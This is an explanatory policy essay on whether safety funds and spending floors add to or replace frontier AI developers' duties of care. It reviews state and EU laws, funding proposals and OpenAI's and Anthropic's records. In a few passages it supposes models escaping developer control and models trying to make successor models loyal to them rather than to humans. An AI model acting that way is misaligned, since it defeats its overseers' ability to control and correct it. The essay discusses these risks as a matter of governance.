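# Whether AI safety funds and required safety spending add to a developer's own safety obligations or replace them

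## Safety duties and safety money

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models. Governments worry that such a model might help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks, or might escape its developer's control. This worry leads to two demands on developers. The first, a safety obligation, is that each developer keep its own systems from causing harm. This obligation can come from statute, liability law or the company's own published commitments. The second is that developers provide money, staff or compute (the computing power used to train, study and run models) for safety.

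A duty to take care is different from a requirement to spend money on safety, though the two can look the same because care costs money. A developer may pay without taking any more care, or may pay and then take less care.

### What a developer owes for its own systems

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, said in November that the administration preferred voluntary safeguards, several bipartisan bills were pending in Congress, and the states were moving ahead with binding rules.

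California acted first, with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities, responds when it finds them, guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages the risks of using its models internally. The statute addresses catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident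 to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. It sets the topics that a company's framework must cover but leaves the content to the company, so it names no test that a model must pass and no level of danger that bars its release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this as a deliberate bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and government bodies verify their claims. The framework is still binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The weakness is that a company can promise little, and can change a promise it regrets as long as it publishes the new version and a justification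 within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The two laws have the same thresholds and share most of their framework language. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

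Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework. The audit does constrain conduct, but a company with a weak framework could still pass by following it.

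The European Union goes furthest in directly prescribing what developers must do. Its AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations or named by the EU's AI Office. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires these providers to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, deliberately attack it to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate the risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that these duties are broadly worded and that the detail is in a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign. Signatories accept outside evaluation of their models, except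 when a model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider can find no adequate experts.

Ordinary negligence law applies alongside the statutes. A person who suffers harm can sue a developer, and must generally show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. How courts will apply this to frontier models is largely unsettled. A well-known American test of reasonable care, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. The formula applies to the particular precaution the defendant omitted, so a developer with a large safety budget can still be negligent for skipping one cheap safety test.

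The three state laws preserve that liability. California's legislature found in SB 53 that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and all three states made their new duties cumulative with existing ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that a senator introduced in February 2026, would instead free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Publishing those documents would take the place of ordinary care, and no safety money would be involved.

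The rest are voluntary commitments. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies (20, by CSIS's count) promised to publish safety frameworks and to assess and mitigate severe risks. These promises concern conduct, but no regulator enforces the commitments themselves, and compliance looks patchy. A tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tam counts among the administration's industry-led safeguards, is also voluntary.

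None of these instruments sets an amount that developers must spend on safety. Complying costs money, and the Illinois audit comes close to a compulsory purchase, but the developer and the auditor agree on the price. The sums of money in these texts serve other purposes. The state laws use revenue to determine which developers they cover. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, also uses development spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill's heaviest duties would fall on companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The bill does not specify how much of that spending must go to safety.

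New York and Illinois collect fees from developers to pay for oversight, but neither state earmarks any of the money for safety research. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, bars a large developer from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state unless it pays a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law. Illinois charges a similar fee.

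### Four forms of safety money

Proposals and pledges on safety money take four basic forms. An earmark is money, staff or compute that a developer reserves for safety work inside the company. A spending floor is a legal minimum for such work, usually a share of the research budget or of compute. An outside fund pools money for safety work by people outside the company. A levy is a compulsory charge on the industry, with the proceeds going to a stated purpose.

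| Form | Who pays | Who spends | On whose systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary earmark | The developer, by choice | The developer | Mostly its own |
| Spending floor | The developer, by law | The developer, within a legal definition of safety work | Mostly its own |
| Voluntary outside fund | Developers, by choice, sometimes alongside other donors | The fund's managers and the researchers they support | Any developer's, or AI systems in general |
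| Levy | Every developer that the law covers | A public body, or an organisation that it appoints | Any developer's, or the industry as a whole |

The third column matters most for the developer's own obligations. Under an earmark or a floor, the developer keeps the money and can spend it on work it already had to do. Suppose the testing and security that SB 53 and Article 55 already require cost a company 6% of its research budget. If all of this work counts toward the floor, a 5% floor would require no extra spending, and an 8% floor would add at most two percentage points. A floor can add spending only if it exceeds the cost of the existing duties or excludes that cost from the count.

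A developer that pays into an outside safety fund still has to assess the risks of its own models. A university group with a grant from the fund may find a better way to detect deception in language models, but its paper is not a risk assessment of the developer's next release. Managers may decide to do less internal work because they feel they have done their share, because the same budget line pays for both, or because the outside work has made some of the internal work unnecessary. The last reason is harmless. If a fund pays for one good test of whether models can help make biological weapons, five developers no longer need to build their own, and each can spend less without taking less care.

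### Additionality, crowding out and relabelling

A student spends $40 a month of her own money on textbooks, and her grandmother starts sending her $60 a month for the same purpose. If the student keeps spending her $40, the total rises to $100 and the whole gift is additional. Additionality is the spending that would not have happened without the gift. More likely, she will spend less of her own money. If the total comes to $70, she is contributing only $10, so $30 of the gift is additional and the other $30 effectively goes to her other purchases. Her $30 cut is an example of crowding out, which is a fall in one party's own effort because someone else, or a separate budget, now supplies part of it.

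Now suppose the grandmother sends nothing and instead makes the student promise to spend at least $60 a month of her own money on textbooks. The student starts recording the $20 worth of novels she has always bought as "textbooks", and meets the target without changing what she buys. Unlike crowding out, which moves real money, this relabelling changes only the accounts.

In symbols, let x₁ be what a developer spends on the safety of its own systems when a rule, pledge or fund is in place, x₀ what it would have spent otherwise, and f what it pays into an outside fund. Then

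additionality = f + (x₁ − x₀)

For an earmark or a floor, f is zero, so only the bracketed term matters. For an outside fund or a levy, crowding out makes the bracketed term negative. Relabelling raises the developer's reported x₁ but does not change the true x₁.

The formula also shows that an outside fund can raise total safety spending while reducing what a developer spends on its own systems. For example, a developer that would have spent $100 million on its own systems might pay $60 million into a fund and cut its own work to $70 million. Total safety spending would rise by $30 million, which the fund's supporters could fairly call a gain, but spending on the developer's own models would fall by 30%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the fund buys and what the developer stopped doing. The developer's safety obligation, however, covers its own systems, so it can't answer someone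 harmed by one of them by pointing to the rise in total spending.

### Inputs, conduct and results

Safety spending is an input, while safety obligations concern what a developer does or achieves. A developer may spend heavily and still fail to meet its obligations, or meet them while spending little. Some obligations require specific conduct, such as Article 55's duty to evaluate a model, and a few proposals require results. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside verifiers would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could not meet that test just by showing how much it had spent.

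Legislators have an understandable reason to favor rules about inputs, because an auditor can count dollars and chips, while nobody knows how to measure the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. But safety spending is a weak guide to how careful a developer is. A large budget may go to work that never affects a release decision, and some of the most important precautions hardly register as safety spending. If a developer holds back a model for three months because a test went badly, it loses three months of revenue, but its safety budget may look the same as before.

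Testing whether safety money adds to a developer's obligations or replaces them requires comparing the care the developer takes with the money in place to the care it would have taken over the same period without it. The second amount, x₀ in the formula above, is a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

Comparing a developer's safety spending with the previous year's is a poor way to measure the effect of a pledge, because everything at these companies is growing. If a safety budget rises from $100 million to $150 million in the year of a pledge, and the whole research budget also rises by half, the pledge may have done nothing. Comparing one developer with another is hardly better, since there are only a handful of them, they watch each other closely, and the same laws cover most of them. Actual safety spending is also hard to find. California, New York and Illinois require large developers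 to publish frameworks, risk summaries and, in Illinois, audit reports, but none of the three requires them to publish what they spend on safety.

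## Proposals to require safety spending, and the arguments over them

None of the laws described above requires a developer to spend a set amount on safety. Proposals for such a requirement differ in whether they measure dollars or compute, what share they would require, and who would check the figures.

### From a third of the budget to a share of compute

The idea of a fixed share dates from October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers released a paper asking companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported at the time. *Science* published a version in 2024. The target is large, at one dollar for safety for every two dollars on everything else, but it is also loose. "Ethical use" could cover work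 on biased hiring software as well as work on models that resist shutdown, and the paper did not specify how to count the money or who would check.

Bengio and his co-authors also wanted governments to hold companies legally liable for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent. The original call therefore proposed safety spending in addition to a duty to take care.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, measures required safety spending in compute rather than money. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2040*. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. Slowing that research frees compute, and the group wanted a rule for how developers should use it. It suggests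 that each developer use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research (work that makes models more capable).

The 70% customer share keeps revenue coming in while shrinking the research the group considers dangerous, but it is not safety spending. At 100%, it would amount to a pause on new frontier models. Developers would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, since otherwise the customer share could help train the next model. A large enough safety share would also slow development, because a chip running safety research can't be used to build new models at the same time. The plan might therefore slow development even if the extra safety research turned out to be useless.

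The hard part of requiring safety spending is defining safety research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the developer knows its own intentions far better than any regulator does. The AI Futures Project would get around this by requiring publication. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that it had published the results and most of the code, except for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used compute set aside for safety on capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

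The floor would start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if developers spent all of it on capabilities, and rise toward 25% once the rules seemed to work. A developer could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The group credits the idea to the researcher Evan Hubinger and recommends that companies and the government pilot a floor of 5% to 20% now.

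The group concedes that publication has a drawback. A company will hesitate to use its production code in an experiment it must publish, so the research may drift away from the systems that matter most. A developer would also find it awkward to publish everything behind the risk assessment of an unreleased model, so much of the work already required by SB 53 or Article 55 would probably not count toward the 25% floor. The spending would therefore be more likely to add to the developer's existing obligations, but less likely to concern its own systems.

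### California's bill and California's report

In October 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker proposed the Frontier AI Safety Act. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, the act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW gives neither the percentage nor a bill number, and it describes the bill as introduced in the article but as still to come in the headline. Becker had probably announced the bill in October without yet filing it, because CalMatters reported in November that legislators could propose new bills when they returned to Sacramento on December 7.

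The most important choices are therefore undecided. "A percentage of their research" could refer to dollars, staff or compute, which can give very different figures for the same company. Someone will have to decide whether the risk assessments a developer already carries out count toward the percentage. The bill's drafters will have to decide whether meeting the percentage helps a developer in court.

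California recently took a similar step with audits. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a registry of AI auditors and a class of state-credentialed verifiers. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, but under one of them an audit can help reduce liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). If Becker's bill treated safety spending the same way, a developer could cite its safety budget as a defense when someone it had harmed accused it of carelessness, and the spending would legally replace part of its safety obligation.

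The state government's own plan takes a different approach. In November the California Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report it prepared with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), emphasizes standards the state sets, outside testing throughout a model's development, and emergency shutdown powers.

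Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains that under the plan developers would also report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Unlike a floor on safety spending, a cap on AI-run research would not require a developer to spend anything on safety. If the state limited AI-run research to, say, 20% of a developer's compute, the developer could use the rest to serve customers or for research that humans direct. A floor gives developers a reason to label ordinary research as "safety", while a cap gives them a reason to label AI-run research as something else. Wiblin supports the cap but says the law's drafters have to solve this problem.

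CalMatters describes a further recommendation, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This levy would fund CalCompute, a public computing program meant to widen access to AI, and not safety research. Because the surcharge would rise with audit fees, a developer would pay more for inviting more scrutiny. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a developer that bought $3 million of auditing would owe $300,000, while one that bought $1 million would owe $100,000. Two other recommendations would weaken the incentive to buy less auditing. Audits would be compulsory, and the agency suggests that state officials might assign the auditors.

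None of these proposals is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported money for CalCompute during his campaign. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority but left out the cap. Wiblin expects that companies might challenge such laws in court, on free speech grounds among others. He adds that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028.

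| Proposal | Base | Share | What counts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | AI research budgets of companies and governments | At least one third | Safety and ethical use | Left open |
| AI Futures Project | A developer's compute | About 5% at first, later perhaps 25% | Research that the developer publishes, or compute that it donates | Outside auditors with internal access |
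| Becker's bill | "Research" | An unspecified percentage | Safety, still to be defined | Independent verifiers |
| California report | A developer's compute | A maximum that the state could set | AI systems doing AI research, still to be defined | The state, with quarterly company reports |

### The case for a floor

The argument for a spending floor starts from competition between developers. A developer that moves people and chips from product work to safety work bears the delay alone, while its rivals and the public share much of the benefit. It may therefore spend less on safety than it would if it could count on the others to do the same. A floor that binds every developer gives it that assurance, and requires the least new spending from companies that were already careful.

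A 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that competitive pressure to invest in capabilities over monitoring and control could make it more likely that developers lose control of their models. It recommends that policymakers determine which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If developers crossed that threshold, the government would use incentives to move compute and talent toward safety research or toward customers. The report does not recommend a permanent minimum for safety spending.

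Bengio argued in 2023 that money for safety had to come fast because AI was progressing much faster than the precautions. Becker warns of an existential risk and asks who would board an airplane with a 10% chance of crashing. These are reasons to want more safety work, but not reasons for a law to fix the amount spent instead of requiring the work itself.

The AI Futures Project offers reasons for a floor, even though a floor is not its first choice. The same required share of compute applies to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. Bribery is also easier to catch, because a company either used the compute as required or did not. Judgments about risk give officials more room to play favorites. The group also expects that regulators who score near-term risk would push companies to keep that risk low, without giving them enough reason to do alignment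 research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) whose benefits come much later. A floor could support that research.

This argument supports spending rules in particular, while much of what people say in favor of AI regulation would support other kinds of rules equally well. For example, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked in 2023 that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, he was making a case for rules of any kind, including rules about conduct.

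### The case for regulating conduct and results

The AI Futures Project also makes the most specific case against relying on spending floors. It imagines a developer that catches its models doing something plainly wrong, such as trying to make the next model loyal to them rather than to humans. The developer should then withdraw the model until it has a fix. A spending floor would not require this, because a developer that devotes 25% of its compute to safety research complies whether or not it withdraws the model. The group adds that a constant share slows progress mostly at low levels of capability, when extra time is least valuable.

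The group's first choice is a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause a catastrophe over a coming period, and the weighted average of their estimates would have to stay under a ceiling. The group's example of a ceiling is a 1% existential risk per month, which it calls enormously high and contrasts with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A company could stay under the ceiling by choosing slower but safer model designs, paying for better monitoring, or giving a named person the authority to withdraw a model.

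Other proposals regulate conduct without quantifying risk. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favors the FRONTIER Act because licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. He thinks detailed technical standards in a statute would not keep up as capabilities and best practices change. King was not writing about percentages, but his point would also apply to a fixed spending percentage, since the right share for this year's models may be wrong for next year's. The FRONTIER Act would enforce its reporting duties with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

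Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. Spending matters only in deciding which companies are covered. Under the framework on which Anthropic based the bill, the rules would apply to a company that trains very large models if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

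In September, senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of the industry, plans a bill to make companies liable when they design AI agents recklessly and the agents cause damage. He predicts that this liability would make companies attend more closely to how they develop and train their models. If he is right, safety spending would rise without a required minimum, because companies would want to protect themselves from lawsuits.

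None of these people was discussing spending floors, so their remarks don't show that they oppose them. The same is true of the industry groups that criticized SB 53 in 2025. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that the bill was overly prescriptive and lacked measurable standards. A fixed percentage would be more prescriptive than SB 53 but easier to measure, so his complaint doesn't show whether he would support one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that California's approach could slow innovation and give the largest companies more market power, according to Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. How far that concern applies to a spending floor would depend on which companies the floor covered.

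The criticism that spending floors encourage box-ticking is plausible. A developer that has to show 10% will look first for whatever is easiest to count as safety spending. Conduct rules have a similar problem, since a company can publish a safety plan and treat that as enough.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that rules will not deal with the risks unless they change companies' incentives in what they test and how they fix problems. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes her on regulation in general, but it is fair to apply her standard to a spending floor. A floor changes how much a company must spend but not what it gains by releasing a model early.

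Conduct rules, however, need qualified evaluators, and Wiblin says there are too few to audit every developer in depth. The AI Futures Project concedes that risk estimates are subjective, that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a badly run system could displace methods that are harder to game.

### The case for taking the money out of developers' hands

A developer that pays for research on its own models usually chooses the questions, holds the data and decides what to publish. It has little reason to fund a study that might delay its next release. One remedy is for the developer to pay and somebody else to decide what to study.

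Those who explicitly make the conflict-of-interest argument, though, mostly make it about auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. The California agency hopes to reduce this problem by having state officials assign evaluations. Truthout objects to Anthropic's draft bill on similar grounds, because developers could end up paying the evaluators' salaries. Hawley objects instead to the companies having any role in drafting the rules.

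This argument applies only partly to research funding. An auditor judges its client, and a client that dislikes the judgment can hire a different auditor next time. A university group with a grant to study deception in language models does not decide whether any company has complied with the law, so a developer has less reason to pressure it. A developer that controls the grants can still steer researchers away from awkward topics, which is a reason to have an independent fund or a public body award them instead. But outside researchers need unreleased models, training data and internal logs to study the riskiest systems, and the developer holds all of these. Even a fully independent fund could therefore pay mostly for work on older or weaker models.

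The AI Futures Project's floor partly addresses the conflict of interest. The developer keeps the compute and chooses the research but no longer controls whether the results are published. If it donates the compute to a nonprofit, it also gives up the choice of research, though it would keep some influence if it could pick the nonprofit.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, beginning with how much developers would spend on safety anyway. If safety research already takes 10% of a developer's compute, a floor of one third would more than triple that share. The AI Futures Project's starting floor of 5% counts only published research and donated compute, but the same developer could meet it by publishing half of its existing safety research. The case for binding every company at once also depends on why spending is low. A common floor addresses the cause if competition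 holds spending down, but managers who think more safety work is unnecessary will look for ways to meet the floor only on paper. California's quarterly compute reports could show what share of compute now goes to safety, if they separate safety work from other uses.

A spending floor also requires someone to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, unless the rule can be designed to avoid the need. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find this very difficult because most research will be a mixture of the two. In its projections, it assumes that putting 25% of compute into safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used directly for capabilities research. With only 5% officially left for capabilities, that would double the effective share to 10%.

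Those who would regulate conduct and results instead of spending assume that outsiders can tell adequate precautions from inadequate ones. So far there is little evidence to support a numerical limit on risk. METR has assessed risks at companies that voluntarily gave it access, but the AI Futures Project points out that METR's report contains no quantitative estimates.

The argument for moving required safety spending outside the company holds only if developers' control distorts safety research and outsiders could do better with the access they would get. A developer's own staff may be the only people who can find a flaw in its next model, but they may also be the only ones with a reason to keep quiet about it.

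A developer that has met a minimum spending requirement or paid into a safety fund might cut back on its other precautions. Supporters of both measures tend to assume it would not, and the case for either weakens if managers cut testing in response.

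## What developers have promised and spent on their own safety work

The record of AI developers offers little direct evidence on whether managers cut testing once they have paid for safety some other way, but more on whether resources reserved for safety reach the people doing the safety work. In the best-documented case, OpenAI promised compute for safety in 2023, and most of it apparently never arrived.

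### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team with a four-year goal of working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, who already ran the company's alignment research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, and further down it said it would spread that amount "over the next four years".

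OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports Leike as saying that most of the earlier alignment team had joined the new one, so the new team added fewer staff than it appeared to. OpenAI was also hiring, but compute was the main thing the pledge could add.

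Kahn (2024), citing about six people who knew the team's work, reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could request more between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

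Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team had to secure its compute again every quarter, which an earmark should have made unnecessary. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

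Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team will notice its refused requests more readily than alignment work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI had dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work outside Superalignment toward the 20%. But it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. When Leike resigned, he said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He gave no percentage, so the claim that the team never came near 20% rests on the anonymous sources.

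Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's criticism with thanks and a promise to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to put much more weight on testing models under development, and less on theoretical approaches to making future models safe. Testing the next release is closer to what a developer owes for its own systems, and SB 53 and Article 55 now require this kind of work, whereas Superalignment was working on models that did not exist yet. If OpenAI moved resources from Superalignment to testing, it may have taken more care with the models it was selling even as the earmark ended. Kahn reports no amounts for the testing, so it's impossible to say whether total safety work rose or fell.

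### A share of a fixed base

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge did not cover compute it bought later. The South China Morning Post, however, described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total.

Even with the base fixed, the yearly amount was unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute at the end. To see how much the yearly amount matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800. The table gives the pledged compute as a share of everything OpenAI would have had.

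| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Only the amount in the last row grows in step with the company, and OpenAI did not promish that amount. The assumed doubling is not extreme for this industry. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), reports from Anthropic's accounts that the company's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion.

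The third row also shows how hard it would be to prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could in theory still deliver most of the compute in the final months. Anyone who watched OpenAI disband the team would naturally doubt that it will, but the pledge had no yearly minimum that could settle the question sooner.

This evidence doesn't show that the pledge added nothing. Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with the promised amount, but additionality depends on what the team would have received without the pledge. It might have received even less compute, or never have existed. The publicity might also have made a small allocation easier to defend inside the company. Distinguishing these possibilities would require OpenAI's compute budgets from before July 2023, or a similar company that made no pledge for comparison.

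OpenAI does not appear to have promised a fixed share of compute for its own safety research since then. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its AI systems, and released the first six. Outsiders can check whether these reports appear, which they could not do with the compute pledge, but a developer can publish them without spending any particular amount on fixing the problems.

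### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic has come closest to publishing how much a developer puts into safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, reports how much of the company's research AI systems do, how well the company oversees them, and how it divides its compute. During one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was about 12%.

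These are company figures, and Gan points out that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. A developer facing a spending floor would have a strong incentive to count that work as safety instead, so the same week's work could produce a noticeably higher number. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and have outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company.

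The 6% is a share of research compute, and most proposals for a floor use a different base. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, allows a rough conversion. The company reported $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes $2.38 billion of that to serving paying customers, up to an estimated $640 million to free access, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. If 6% of the last amount went to safety, that would be about $360 million in six months, or 4% of the total.

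This estimate could easily be off. It extrapolates from one week in July to the six months before it, counts some work that isn't research as "internal use", and leaves out salaries. Still, it suggests that the proposals in the previous section would require real changes. Anthropic would probably fall a little short of the AI Futures Project's starting floor and far short of the later 25%. Bengio and his co-authors asked for a third of research budgets, which is more than five times the share of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety by this estimate, although one is a share of money and the other a share of compute.

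Anthropic gave investors less detail than it gave the public. It did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus and described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

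Money looks the least scarce of these. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Anthropic's holdings at the end of June 2026 as $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Compute looks scarcer, since Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more than it has available. Earmarking money for safety would therefore burden the company relatively little, and might not buy its safety researchers any more chips for a year or two. Earmarking compute would immediately take chips away from customers or new models.

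It would also need accounts that Anthropic doesn't keep. Gan quotes the company as describing its compute as a single pool, which it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Staff can label one week's work after the fact, as they did in July, but doing so doesn't reserve a share of the budget for safety all year.

### The other developers

The available spending shares for OpenAI cover research of every kind. Gan cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Anthropic is about 60%. Calculating a safety share from these estimates requires a figure like Anthropic's 6%, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published one.

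| Developer | Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of research compute, one week in July 2026 | Safety work | The company's own labels |
| Anthropic | At least 73% of compute spending, first half of 2026 | Everything except paying customers | Gan's reading of the company's accounts |
| Anthropic | About 60% of compute spending, 2025 | All research and development | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
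| OpenAI | About 75% of compute spending in 2024, about 50% in 2025 | All research and development | Outside estimates by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | About 25 people, May 2024 | The Superalignment team as it closed | Press report by Kahn |

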